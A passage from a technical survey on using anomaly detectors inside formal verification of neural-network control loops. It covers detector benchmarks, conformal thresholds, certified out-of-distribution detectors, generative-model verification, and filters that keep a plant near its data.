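Results for single faults are more informative than the averages. One fault moved the recorded states by up to two standard deviations and also increased their spread. This fault is the closest to what a detector in a proof has to recognize, and two simple methods detected it almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.997 for the kernel density estimate and 0.981 for the Mahalanobis distance. A large shift is therefore easy to recognize with eight variables, and presumably with three.

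Individual states still looked normal under two other faults. One replaced each observation with an earlier one, up to ten steps old, and the best AUROC was 0.697. The other changed the lander's motion only when the main engine fired, and the best AUROC was 0.636. A detector that scores states and inputs is unlikely to detect that the plant no longer behaves as it did in the log. This limits what acceptance can establish about f, however well the detector models the data.

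The benchmark also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still make poor decisions. When a fault exaggerated every movement of the lander, the dynamics-model detector reached an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297 of the 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and most abnormal scores stayed below it. With a stuck engine command, the kernel density estimate had an AUROC of 0.919, but a threshold that caught 95% of the abnormal steps would also have rejected 51% of the normal ones.

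The choice of normal points also affects the AUROC. The divergence score reached 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps before and after the fault, but only 0.539 when they compared steps at the same times. The score had mostly been distinguishing early steps from late ones, which it did with an AUROC of 0.812 even in trajectories without a fault.

All these numbers come from one simulator and one controller. The benchmark includes no normalizing flow and no one-class classifier. Its kernel density estimate is a fair stand-in for the one-class support vector machine, since both sum kernels centred on many recorded points, but it has no method similar to Deep SVDD. The earlier benchmarks that Mittag and colleagues list change a simulator's physical parameters or corrupt its observations, and one includes a detector that applies isolation forests to features of the trajectory. These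 earlier benchmarks also measure performance on sampled faults rather than on the worst accepted state.

### What a threshold guarantees

Most detectors in the benchmark use a high percentile of normal scores as their threshold. Conformal calibration chooses the threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on the false rejection rate. It takes n normal points not used in training, sorts their scores in ascending order, and uses the score in position k as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the tolerated rate of false rejection. If a new point comes from the same source as the n points, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the detector rejects it with a probability of at most α.

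With 999 points and α = 0.01, k is 990. With fewer than 99 points, k exceeds n, so no finite threshold can guarantee a rate of 1%. Using the highest of n scores as the threshold, as the dynamics-model detector did, guarantees a rate of at most 1/(n + 1). These guarantees apply to the average rate over possible calibration samples. For any one sample of 999 points, the true rate will usually lie between about 0.4% and 1.6%.

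This guarantee holds for any detector and any distribution, but consecutive steps of a trajectory are not independent draws from one distribution. It is better to calibrate on whole trajectories, scoring each ten-step trajectory by its highest step score and applying the same rule to those scores. With 199 trajectories and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 190th smallest score, and the detector accepts all ten steps of at least 95% of new trajectories. This method doesn't require the steps to be independent or a single-step rejection rate to be multiplied by ten.

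The neural controller may drive differently from the person who recorded the log, so the engineer would have to calibrate on the controller's own runs with the real cart. Hodge and colleagues point out that some data for safety-critical systems are too dangerous or expensive to collect. Runs that end close to the barrier are an example.

A threshold set on normal data alone doesn't control false acceptances, even if it is calibrated. A detector that ignores its input and returns a random number can be calibrated to reject 1% of normal points, but it then accepts 99% of all other points. The autoencoder with the score |p + u|/2 can meet the same guarantee of 1% false rejections while accepting a speed of 10.

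Combining detectors reduces false acceptances without requiring examples of them. If the query requires two detectors to accept, a point is falsely accepted only if it passes both. The simplest detector to add to an autoencoder or a flow is a box that limits p, v and u to their recorded ranges. It adds six linear inequalities per step and excludes every distant region, including the speed of 10. It reduces coverage only slightly, because a new point from the same source as 10,000 recorded triples falls outside the box with a probability of at most 6 in 10,001. The remaining false acceptances are inside the box, in the holes and corners of the data.

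With only three inputs, an engineer can search for false acceptances systematically. A grid with 100 values for each of p, v and u has a million points, which a small detector can score in seconds. Any accepted grid point far from every recorded triple is a false acceptance that a solver could use. For the lander's eight state variables, an equally fine grid would need 10¹⁶ points. Even for the cart, the grid could miss an accepted region thin enough to fit between its points.

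## Certificates for the detectors themselves

A certificate covers a whole region, whereas a grid can miss false acceptances between its points. For a detector in a verification query, a certificate could establish stability, closeness or accuracy. Stability means that a small change in the input changes the score only a little. Closeness means that every accepted point lies near recorded data. Accuracy means that the dynamics model f predicts well at every accepted point.

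Published certificates mostly establish stability, and a few establish a weak form of closeness. A certificate for the detector alone can't establish accuracy, because it contains no information about the plant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier's certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that is confidently wrong at one point therefore stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region.

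### Classifiers with provably low confidence

Much of the work on certified detection concerns image classifiers that use their own confidence, the probability they assign to the most likely class, as the detection score. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. An ordinary ReLU classifier is a poor detector far from its training data, because it is affine there and its confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction.

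Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, prevent this by adding two density estimates, one for familiar images and one for unfamiliar ones. Each is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. The final prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's answer and a uniform guess, and the guess gets more weight where the unfamiliar density is higher. Let ρ be the familiar density divided by the unfamiliar one. If both kinds of image are equally common and there are M classes, then

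confidence ≤ (1 + (M − 1)·ρ)/M.

The theorem requires every Gaussian for unfamiliar images to be wider than every Gaussian for familiar ones, so that ρ falls to zero with distance. For example, if the input is one-dimensional and there is one Gaussian of each kind, both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones, then ρ is about 0.005 at a distance of 4. The confidence over ten classes is therefore at most 10.4% there. The theorem also gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which the confidence stays below a chosen level.

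A second bound covers a ball around any chosen point. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and computed the largest ball around each in which their classifier's confidence can't exceed 1.1/M. They then searched these balls for images that fool other detectors, including outlier exposure, a popular method that trains a classifier to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images. In every ball, the search found an image on which the outlier-exposure classifier was more confident than on the median real image. The guarantee raised the classification error from 5.6% to 5.8% on the CIFAR-10 photographs and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

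Meinke and Hein chose Gaussians because normalizing flows give no direct control over the likelihood far from the data. Flows do have a weaker guarantee. A flow accepts the points that T maps into a ball of radius r, so if the inverse of T stretches distances by at most a factor L, every accepted point lies within L·r of the point that T maps to 0. With L = 3 and the radius of 8.41 from the earlier Laplace example, this bound is about 25. The accepted set is therefore bounded, unlike that of an ordinary autoencoder, but the bound may be far too loose to show that accepted points are close to the data.

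Gaussian mixtures are too simple to separate unfamiliar images from similar familiar ones. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use bound propagation instead. For each unfamiliar training image, they compute an upper bound on the classifier's confidence over all images that differ from it by at most ε in each pixel value, and they train the classifier to lower this bound. For CIFAR-10, ε was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a hardly visible change.

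They report a guaranteed AUROC, which uses this upper bound as the score of each unfamiliar test image. A classifier trained on house numbers reached a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981 against CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. The method worked less well with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Applying the bound to every unfamiliar training image gave a guaranteed AUROC of 0.569 against house numbers, but the ordinary AUROC was only 0.755, compared with 0.877 for a classifier trained without the method.

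*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) introduced ProoD, which combines two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability d that an image is familiar, and a standard classifier of any size predicts the class. The final prediction is d times the classifier's class probabilities plus (1 − d) times the uniform distribution. With K classes, the confidence is therefore at most 1/K + d·(K − 1)/K, whatever the classifier outputs. If bound propagation shows that d stays below 0.2 throughout a ball of inputs, the confidence over ten classes stays below 28% there.

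The table compares classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images and ε = 0.01. For the attack column, a search algorithm altered each unfamiliar image within its ball to raise the score.

| Detector | Classification accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
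| Method of Bitterwolf and colleagues | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD loses almost no accuracy, but its guaranteed AUROC is barely better than guessing. A proof also needs a fixed threshold, and at the one that accepts 95% of familiar images, Meinke and colleagues could not give a useful bound on the rate of false acceptances under attack, for ProoD or any other method they tested. A solver can exploit the worst case over all unfamiliar images, but they decided not to measure it because a single image with high confidence would bring the result close to zero.

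A detector for the cart could easily reuse one part of ProoD's design, which is that all the weights in the discriminator's last layer are negative. The hidden outputs feeding that layer can't be negative, so if any of them keeps growing with distance from the data, d falls to 0. Constraining the weights this way adds no neurons to the query. The proof doesn't cover directions in which no hidden output grows. The team searched for directions in which d stays high, but d fell to 0 in all 100 that the search returned.

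### A one-class classifier that measures distance

A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if its outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Every ReLU network has such a constant, but ordinary training doesn't control it. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on the network's constant, which Brau and colleagues describe as typically far too pessimistic.

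In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), Béthune, Novello and colleagues instead build a one-class classifier whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths, and its activation function sorts neuron values within small groups. For groups of two, a solver can encode the sorting with one ReLU per pair, because max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0) and min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0).

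The network is meant to learn the signed distance S(w) from w to the boundary of the region that the data fill, which is positive if w lies inside the region and negative if w lies outside. The network's score, n(w), is therefore higher for more familiar points, unlike a reconstruction error, which is lower for them. The detector accepts w if n(w) is at least 0.

Training needs unfamiliar points as well as recorded ones. With y = 1 for recorded points and y = −1 for unfamiliar ones, the loss is

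λ · max(0, m − y·n(w)) − y·n(w).

The first term penalizes points whose scores are on the wrong side of zero or within the margin m of it. The second pushes the scores of the two groups as far apart as the limit on the slope allows.

According to the theorem, the 1-Lipschitz function n that minimizes the average loss satisfies n(w) = S(w) + m on both the data and the unfamiliar points. Suppose the data fill the interval from 0 to 1 and m = 0.05. The score is then 0.55 at the midpoint, 0.05 at either end and −0.95 at w = 2. It reaches zero at 1.05, so the detector accepts points up to 0.05 beyond the data.

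The theorem assumes that the unfamiliar points are at least 2m from the data and fill the rest of a bounded region. It also assumes unlimited data and exact minimization over all 1-Lipschitz functions, which no real training run achieves.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem is slightly too strong. Its proof assumes that the first term of the loss is zero at the minimum, which isn't always true for a finite λ. In the example, suppose the unfamiliar points are spread evenly over the rest of the range from −5 to 10, leaving the required gaps of 0.1. Moving the peak of the score slightly to the left lowers the score by a small amount r everywhere to the right of the peak. This affects about half of the data and 64.5% of the unfamiliar points, which improves the second term by about 0.145r. The penalty in the first term grows only in proportion to λr², so the total loss falls for a small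 enough r. The signed distance is therefore not the exact minimum here, although the difference shrinks as λ grows.

The training procedure also introduces errors. It draws points uniformly from a large box, labels them unfamiliar, and moves them towards the current boundary. For tables of measurements, each side of the box is ten standard deviations long. If the cart's three inputs were uniformly distributed, about 4% of the initial points would fall within the range of the data and be mislabelled. Béthune and colleagues assume that recorded points outnumber the mislabelled ones. They also use a faster variant of the procedure and acknowledge that the theorem's guarantee does not hold for it.

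None of this affects stability, which follows from the architecture alone. If an attacker can move any point by at most ε, no score changes by more than ε. The certified AUROC is therefore the probability that a random normal point scores at least 2ε higher than a random abnormal one. Computing it requires only the scores used for the ordinary AUROC.

| Data | ε = 0 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.14 | ε = 0.28 | Deep SVDD, ε = 0 |
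|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.575 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.574 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.384 | 0.225 | 0.648 |

These are averages over ten detectors, each trained on one class and tested against the other nine. On digits, the method is no worse than Deep SVDD, which has no certificate. On photographs, it is hardly better than guessing even without an attack, and in a test on cats against dogs, its AUROC barely exceeded 0.55. Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of what a picture shows. It suits a cart's position and velocity better, provided the inputs are scaled sensibly.

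The team also tested the method on 19 tables of measurements. Its average rank among 15 methods was 7.1, ahead of Deep SVDD at 11.2 and close to the one-class support vector machine at 7.5, but behind the isolation forest at 4.5. Its AUROC was 0.991 on space shuttle data and 0.959 on thyroid measurements. Two of the tables have three inputs, like the cart. On one, its average AUROC was 0.871, against 0.897 for the isolation forest. On the other, it was 0.675, against 0.9996, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across runs, so an engineer would have to check each trained network separately.

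These results are for the best of four margins on each table, so they are somewhat optimistic. But the training data included the unlabelled anomalies, which makes the task harder than for a cart with a clean log. The paper gives no certified AUROC for the tables.

### Accepting a whole box with one evaluation

In a closed loop, bound propagation produces a box of possible values of (p, v, u) at each step. Let c be the centre of the box and R its Euclidean radius, the distance from the centre to a corner. No point in the box is farther than R from c, so a detector with a Lipschitz constant of 1 satisfies

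n(w) ≥ n(c) − R for every w in the box.

If n(c) is at least R, the detector accepts the whole box, so the query doesn't need to encode the detector at that step. If n(c) is below −R, the solver can discard the box.

Suppose that at step 3, p lies between 0.30 and 0.40, v between 0.46 and 0.54, and u between −0.37 and −0.33. The half-widths are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, so R is about 0.067. If the score at the centre is 0.10, every score in the box is at least 0.033, and the detector accepts the whole box. A score of 0.03 at the centre would not be enough to determine whether it does. Halving all three sides would give eight boxes with a radius of 0.034, and the solver would evaluate the network once for each.

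This test is valid even if training failed to learn the signed distance, because it relies only on the Lipschitz constant. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024), which uses the same loss to represent solid shapes, emphasizes that such a network can't overestimate distances. More precisely, the score never exceeds the distance to the network's own boundary. An underestimate can make the test inconclusive, but it can't cause a box to be wrongly accepted. Numerical errors can push the constant slightly above 1, so the engineer should compute an upper bound on it for the finished network. With a constant of 1.05, the centre in the example would need a score of at least 0.070.

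The main difficulty is that the logged data can be very thin in some direction. If the driver chose u close to −p and always kept p + u between −0.2 and 0.2, no recorded point is more than 0.141 from the boundary of the data. Apart from the small margin m, an accurate network's score can't exceed that distance, so no box with a larger radius can pass the test. A box whose radius starts at 0.05 and grows by a fifth at every step reaches 0.149 at step 6. From then on, the solver has to split the box or encode the detector, though it can still omit the detector from the earlier steps where the test succeeded.

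A monitor on the plant can use the same property to allow for sensor errors. If the measured state is within 0.04 of the true state, the monitor can require a score of at least 0.04. Then, whenever the monitor admits a measurement, the detector would also accept the true state with the same control input.

### Certificates from 2026

Recent certificates cover several properties, most of which don't concern closeness. For example, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses a classifier's Lipschitz constant to detect deliberately altered inputs. If the classifier clearly favours the correct class for the original image, it can't clearly favour a wrong class after a small change. The method requires no retraining but applies only to small changes to a familiar input. An unfamiliar state that the loop reaches by itself may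 not be close to any familiar one.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies a limit on false rejections for a detector that updates itself during operation. In a stress test, an attacker moved each unfamiliar point part way towards its nearest familiar neighbour. The certificate held throughout, and the average rate of false rejections fell from 5.8% to 4.5%. But the share of unfamiliar points that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the attacker moved them a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters. It may no longer be necessary to reject points moved three quarters of the way, but the drop at a quarter is a weakness.

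Other recent work tests robustness without certifying it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) scores several noisy copies of an image and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Under attack, its AUROC was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, but a stronger attack might still succeed. The method would also make a verification query considerably larger, because every step would need a separate copy of the detector for each noisy image.

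The recent result nearest to a certificate of closeness is in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026). Each unit in the middle layer of the paper's autoencoder represents a box and measures how well the input fits inside it. For inputs well outside all the boxes, the code is nearly constant, so the decoder returns almost the same point. The reconstruction error therefore grows with the input's distance from that point. If the decoder has a known Lipschitz constant, this gives a certified lower bound on the error.

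The theorem applies only if the input lies beyond all the boxes in every coordinate that they restrict. A cart with an ordinary position and force but an excessive velocity usually lies beyond them in only one coordinate, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs in the gaps between boxes. The method clips each input to its recorded range before scoring it, so a velocity of 10 gets the same score as the highest recorded velocity. A query would need separate limits on p, v and u to exclude such states.

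On six data sets, the bound held for every test point outside the boxes, including points that don't meet the theorem's conditions. Restricting the decoder lowered the average AUROC from 0.908 to 0.851. The drop was small on satellite images, from 0.999 to 0.987, and large on glass samples, from 0.891 to 0.744. The layer of boxes uses smooth exponential functions, so a linear solver couldn't encode this detector exactly.

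### Searching for accepted points far from the data

Closeness depends only on the detector and the log, so a solver can test it without the closed loop. The engineer first covers the recorded triples with boxes. The solver then looks for a triple that the detector accepts and that lies within the monitor's limits on p, v and u but outside every box. Encoding that a triple is outside a box takes six binary variables, as rejection under the maximum norm does. With 20 boxes and the earlier autoencoder, the query has 120 binary variables for the boxes and 32 ReLUs. This test should take much less time than the ten-step query with the same detector, which has 1,280 ReLUs. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a detector like this.

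The autoencoder whose score is |p + u|/2 assigns a score of zero to the triple (0.9, 1, −0.9), which describes a fast cart close to the barrier. If the driver always slowed down before the barrier, the log contains no triple near this one. The solver would then find this triple or a similar one, and the engineer could use it to retrain the detector.

If no such point exists, the boxes contain the whole accepted set. They can then replace the detector in the loop's query, with 20 binary variables per step. The monitor could also check the boxes directly, so the detector is useful only if it follows the data more closely than the boxes do, for example by excluding corners that contain no data.

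The boxes can't be arbitrarily small. If 10,000 triples are drawn uniformly at random from their range, dividing each input's range into ten intervals gives 1,000 boxes with ten triples each on average. Using 20 intervals gives 8,000 boxes, about 29% of which are empty by chance. The solver would report accepted points in these empty boxes as false acceptances, even though the data surround them.

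A 1-Lipschitz detector allows a simpler test, because its scores at the million points of the earlier grid also bound its scores between them. If each input runs from −1 to 1, each point is the centre of a cell with sides of 0.02 and a Euclidean radius of 0.0173. If the score at a cell's centre is below −0.0173, the detector rejects the entire cell. The remaining cells contain the whole accepted set, and a program can check how far each is from the nearest recorded triple. Like any such grid, this is practical only with a few inputs.

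An ordinary autoencoder makes the grid much less precise. If its encoder and decoder together have a Lipschitz constant of 20, the reconstruction error in any component can change up to 21 times as fast as the input, so it may vary by up to 0.36 between a cell's centre and its corners. The grid can rule out a cell only if the error at its centre exceeds the threshold by more than 0.36.

Proving that every accepted point lies close to the recorded data bounds f's error there only under an assumption about the plant. Suppose that f's error is at most 0.01 at every recorded triple, and that both f and the plant have a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. The error is then at most 0.01 + 3d at a distance d from the nearest recorded triple. The one-variable proof held for errors below 0.05, so a similar margin would require every accepted point to lie within about 0.013 of a recorded one. Boxes with sides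 of 0.1 guarantee only that the distance is at most 0.17, which allows an error of up to 0.53. An engineer can compute an upper bound on f's constant from its weights, but the plant's constant has to come from physics or further measurements.

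## Closed-loop studies with learned data models

None of the closed-loop studies closest to the full proposal puts a detector into a verification query, and no other published study appears to have done so. Some of the closest studies prove properties of a loop in which a network generates the camera's images. Others use a learned density to keep a plant near the data it was learned from, or statistically bound the dynamics model's error instead of scoring how familiar an input is.

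### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. Its state is its distance from the centre line and its heading error. A network estimates both from a wing camera's image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. The equations of motion are standard, but no equation describes the camera image, because it depends on details beyond the state, such as the dashes of the centre line.

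The team therefore trained a convolutional generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It takes the two state variables and two latent numbers, which stand for everything else, and produces an image of 8 × 16 pixels. For the proof, the team trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to copy the generator, and connected the copy to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels. A generator can work at every step here because the loop determines the aircraft's state but leaves the latent numbers free, whereas in the cart's loop the starting state determines everything that follows.

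Katz and colleagues divided the range of each state variable into 128 intervals, which gives 16,384 cells, instead of unrolling the loop. For each cell, a branch-and-bound search found the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all permitted latent numbers. They then used the equations of motion to compute a rectangle containing every possible next state, and linked the cell to every cell the rectangle touched. If no path of links leads from a cell to one off the runway, an aircraft starting in that cell stays on the runway for any number of steps.

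They proved two properties this way. The aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it also reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. Both proofs cover the closed loop, but only for images that the generator can produce.

The team also reduced the range of those images. They had trained the generator with two latent numbers between −1 and 1, but early verification results showed that it often produced artifacts near the edges of that range, so they limited both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the latent square, which training had sampled uniformly. To check that little was lost, the team used a solver to find the generator's closest match to each training image, and the cut didn't significantly change the distances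 between them. The check is sensible, but it doesn't show how the controller responds to the remaining differences. Also, no monitor on the aircraft checks whether a real image lies within the generator's range.

The proofs assume one steering decision per second. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) repeated the analysis at higher rates. The share of the state space they could verify fell from 90% at one decision per second to 76% at ten and 0% at 100. Rounding to whole cells helps to explain the drop. If the cells cover the range of the training images, each is about 17 centimetres wide. At 100 decisions per second, the aircraft moves 5 centimetres between decisions, but the analysis may move it by a whole cell.

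Their own method, which allows for continuous steering, raised the share to 84%. It replaces the controller in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. The 84% is not fully proven, because the two verifiers used to check the margins left about 80% of the cells unresolved, even though one had a 12-hour limit.

### Removing the latent numbers

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, object to the latent numbers because they have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range is needed to cover the real camera's images. A verifier therefore has to allow a wide range, which admits many images the camera would never take, and the resulting overestimates accumulate from step to step.

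Their generator has no latent variables and computes a single image from each state. Training gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller and penalizes differences between the controller's actions on the generated and real images. Together, the generator and controller have about 31,000 hidden ReLUs, so the team used bound propagation one step at a time over 20 steps.

The table compares this generator with one that has two latent variables, on the same ten starting boxes for each simulated system. The margin is the amount by which a trajectory satisfies the property, and a narrower computed range for the margin means a tighter analysis. The deviation is the average difference between the state in the loop with the generator and the state in the loop with the real camera, as a share of the state's range.

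| System | Range of margin, with latent numbers | Without | Deviation, with latent numbers | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.963 | 0.014 | 5.49% | 0.80% |
| Car on a hill | 0.322 | 0.173 | 3.52% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Braking car | 1.832 | 0.477 | 5.26% | 4.45% |

The improvement is convincing for these systems, whose definition assumes that the state determines the image. On a runway, however, the same state can produce different images, and a generator that outputs one image per state omits the others. The analysis is then tighter partly because it covers fewer images. Geng and colleagues say that their certificates hold only for the loop with the generator, and that large changes in lighting may cause difficulties. Only test results connect the certificates to the real loop.

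Their rule for splitting inconclusive boxes could be useful for a loop with a detector. It halves a box along the variable that most changes the controller's actions over the whole trajectory. On the pole system, which has four state variables, this left 8% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds. Splitting along the variable with the largest effect on the property left 63% undecided, because that rule rarely split the cart's velocity. The velocity hardly affects whether the pole stays up, but it changes the images at later steps. A variable that hardly affects safety might similarly determine whether a detector accepts later states, so a splitting rule should probably consider the detector's score too.

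### Accepted now, rejected later

A detector that accepts the current state may reject later ones. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for planners. Its planner uses a learned dynamics model to choose the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, executes the first action and plans again. A normalizing flow estimates the density of the training data, and the obvious constraint is to keep this density above a threshold c at every planned step.

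This fails, for example, when x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and the control input u can be anything from −0.1 to 0. The detector accepts all such inputs as long as x is at most 1. From x = 0.6, the strongest input, −0.1, leads to 0.62, then 0.644, and so on. A planner that looks five steps ahead finds only accepted states. But even with the strongest input at every step, x exceeds 1 at the ninth step, because the input can stop the growth only if x is at most 0.5.

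A nine-step horizon would reveal the problem here, but Kang and colleagues show that no fixed horizon is always long enough. For any horizon H, they construct a log of a point moving along the integers from 0. To the right, the log contains only steps further right until the point reaches H, where the recorded actions are so varied that each one is rare. To the left, the logged steps lead to a place where the point can stay. The planner earns a reward for moving right, and H steps to the right satisfy the density constraint, so it takes the first one. After that, the log contains no way back. With H = 10 and 100 different actions at H, each step on the way has a probability of 1/22, but each action at H has a probability of at most 1/2,200. This happens even though the planner has exact models of the dynamics and the data distribution.

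Their remedy is to replace the density with a function G that takes the future into account. Let P be the density of the data and f the true dynamics. G is a Lyapunov density model if it is continuous and meets two conditions for every state x and input u:

1. G(x, u) ≥ −log P(x, u).
2. Some next input u′ satisfies G(f(x, u), u′) ≤ G(x, u).

The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a resting point. By the theorem, if G(x(0), u(0)) ≤ −log c, some sequence of later inputs keeps the density at c or above forever. The proof uses condition 2 to find an input u(1) for which G is no larger than before, and so still at most −log c. Repeating the argument gives an input for every later step. By condition 1, −log P ≤ −log c at each step, so P ≥ c.

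The least restrictive function of this kind is

G(x(0), u(0)) = min over u(1), u(2), … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(x(t), u(t)).

The function G(x, u) measures the lowest density that a trajectory starting from state x with input u must pass through, even with the best choice of later inputs. To compute it, one starts with G = −log P and repeatedly replaces G(x, u) with the larger of −log P(x, u) and the smallest value of G(f(x, u), u′) over all u′. For a system with two state variables and one input, computing G on a grid of about four million points took about a minute on a laptop.

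In a neural closed loop, the controller fixes every input, so G is the worst score along the trajectory, with no minimum over inputs. Its level set contains the starting states from which the detector never rejects. For the one-variable system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t), which has no control input, that set contains only x = 0, although the detector accepts every starting state up to 0.9. If the level set contained the whole starting set, the conditional proof would cover every trajectory of the model.

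A verifier could check a trained G for such a loop without unrolling the loop, by searching for a state inside the level set whose successor lies outside. If there is none, no trajectory that starts inside ever leaves. Kang and colleagues didn't try this.

They tested their method on a simulated one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and a model of a patient's blood sugar. They compared an unconstrained planner with planners constrained by G, by the flow's density, and by disagreement among several dynamics models. The planner constrained by G performed best on all three tasks. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, reached its target with a medium one, and stood still with a strict one, staying near the data but making no progress. These are test results, and they used failures such as falls as a proxy for leaving the data.

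The theorem requires an exact G, and the guarantee for a learned G is much weaker. Training uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that gives less weight to distant steps. Even if everything else is perfect, this changes the guaranteed log-density at step t from log c to γ⁻ᵗ log c. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the guaranteed density falls to 0.006 after ten steps and to about 0.000003 after 100. The bound also multiplies the average error in fitting G by at least 1/(c(1 − γ)), which is 10,000 in this example, so an error of 0.001 lowers the guaranteed log-density by at least 10. A variant without the discount avoids the loss over time if the system settles quickly.

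The main version of this analysis also assumes that the error in the estimated log-density is below a fixed limit at every point. The flows that assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to their own training photographs are a reason to doubt this assumption.

### Filters that keep a plant near its data

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, pursue the same aim with a filter that corrects a controller's actions. They train a function B to be positive on recorded safe states and negative on the states that unusual actions lead to. A third training term penalises B if it falls too fast near zero under the recorded actions. At each step, the filter applies the action closest to the controller's choice that meets this condition on B. The filter works on a compressed version of the camera image.

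The table shows the share of time that a simulated robot and a simulated car spent in collision. The robot's share also includes time outside the room. The correction is the total squared change that the filter made to the controller's actions. For the two methods that compare single actions with a threshold, the table uses the best of three thresholds.

| Filter | Robot: time in violation | Robot: correction | Car: time in violation | Car: correction |
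|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Density of the action | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Disagreement among dynamics models | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier function reduced collisions more than the density threshold did, with much smaller corrections. This supports Kang and colleagues' argument that a constraint has to account for where an action leads. But training encourages the conditions on B only at recorded points, and Castañeda and colleagues state that this does not guarantee that the system stays near its data. Their results come from 20 simulations of each task.

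Newer filters use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how that state changes. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced a filter that estimates whether any sequence of actions can still avoid a failure. The latent state has 544 numbers, too many to compute this exactly, so the filter uses a learned approximation.

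*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) adds a detector to a latent safety filter and treats every rejected transition as a failure. A verification query could likewise count both crashes and rejections as violations. A proof would then cover every trajectory of the model instead of only the accepted ones, but it would be harder to obtain, and the solver would need the case splits that rejection constraints require.

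Seo and colleagues compared several detectors on a simulated car whose 1,000 recorded runs never entered the unsafe region. The filter recognized 95% of unsafe states with a detector based on disagreement among several predictors, 87% with a flow that scored the latent state and action together, and only 56% with a flow that scored the latent state alone. The last figure is low because the world model often turns an unfamiliar transition into a familiar-looking prediction. In one example, the car drove into a region missing from the data, and the model's prediction put it back in a safe position.

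The cart's detector avoids part of this problem because it scores p, v and u before f predicts the next state. But if it falsely accepts one unfamiliar triple, f may predict an ordinary next state, and the detector may then accept the rest of the trajectory.

In a simulated task where a robot arm removes the middle block from a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter and 30% with a filter that ignored familiarity. Adding a flow lowered the rate to 24%, and adding the disagreement detector lowered it to 20%. Seo and colleagues set each threshold by conformal calibration on whole trajectories, which limits only false rejections. They do not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

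A filter that reads a latent state also loses any information the encoder discards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent state, the filter has to make the same decision for both. The cart's detector has this problem only if it reads a hidden layer of f instead of the state.

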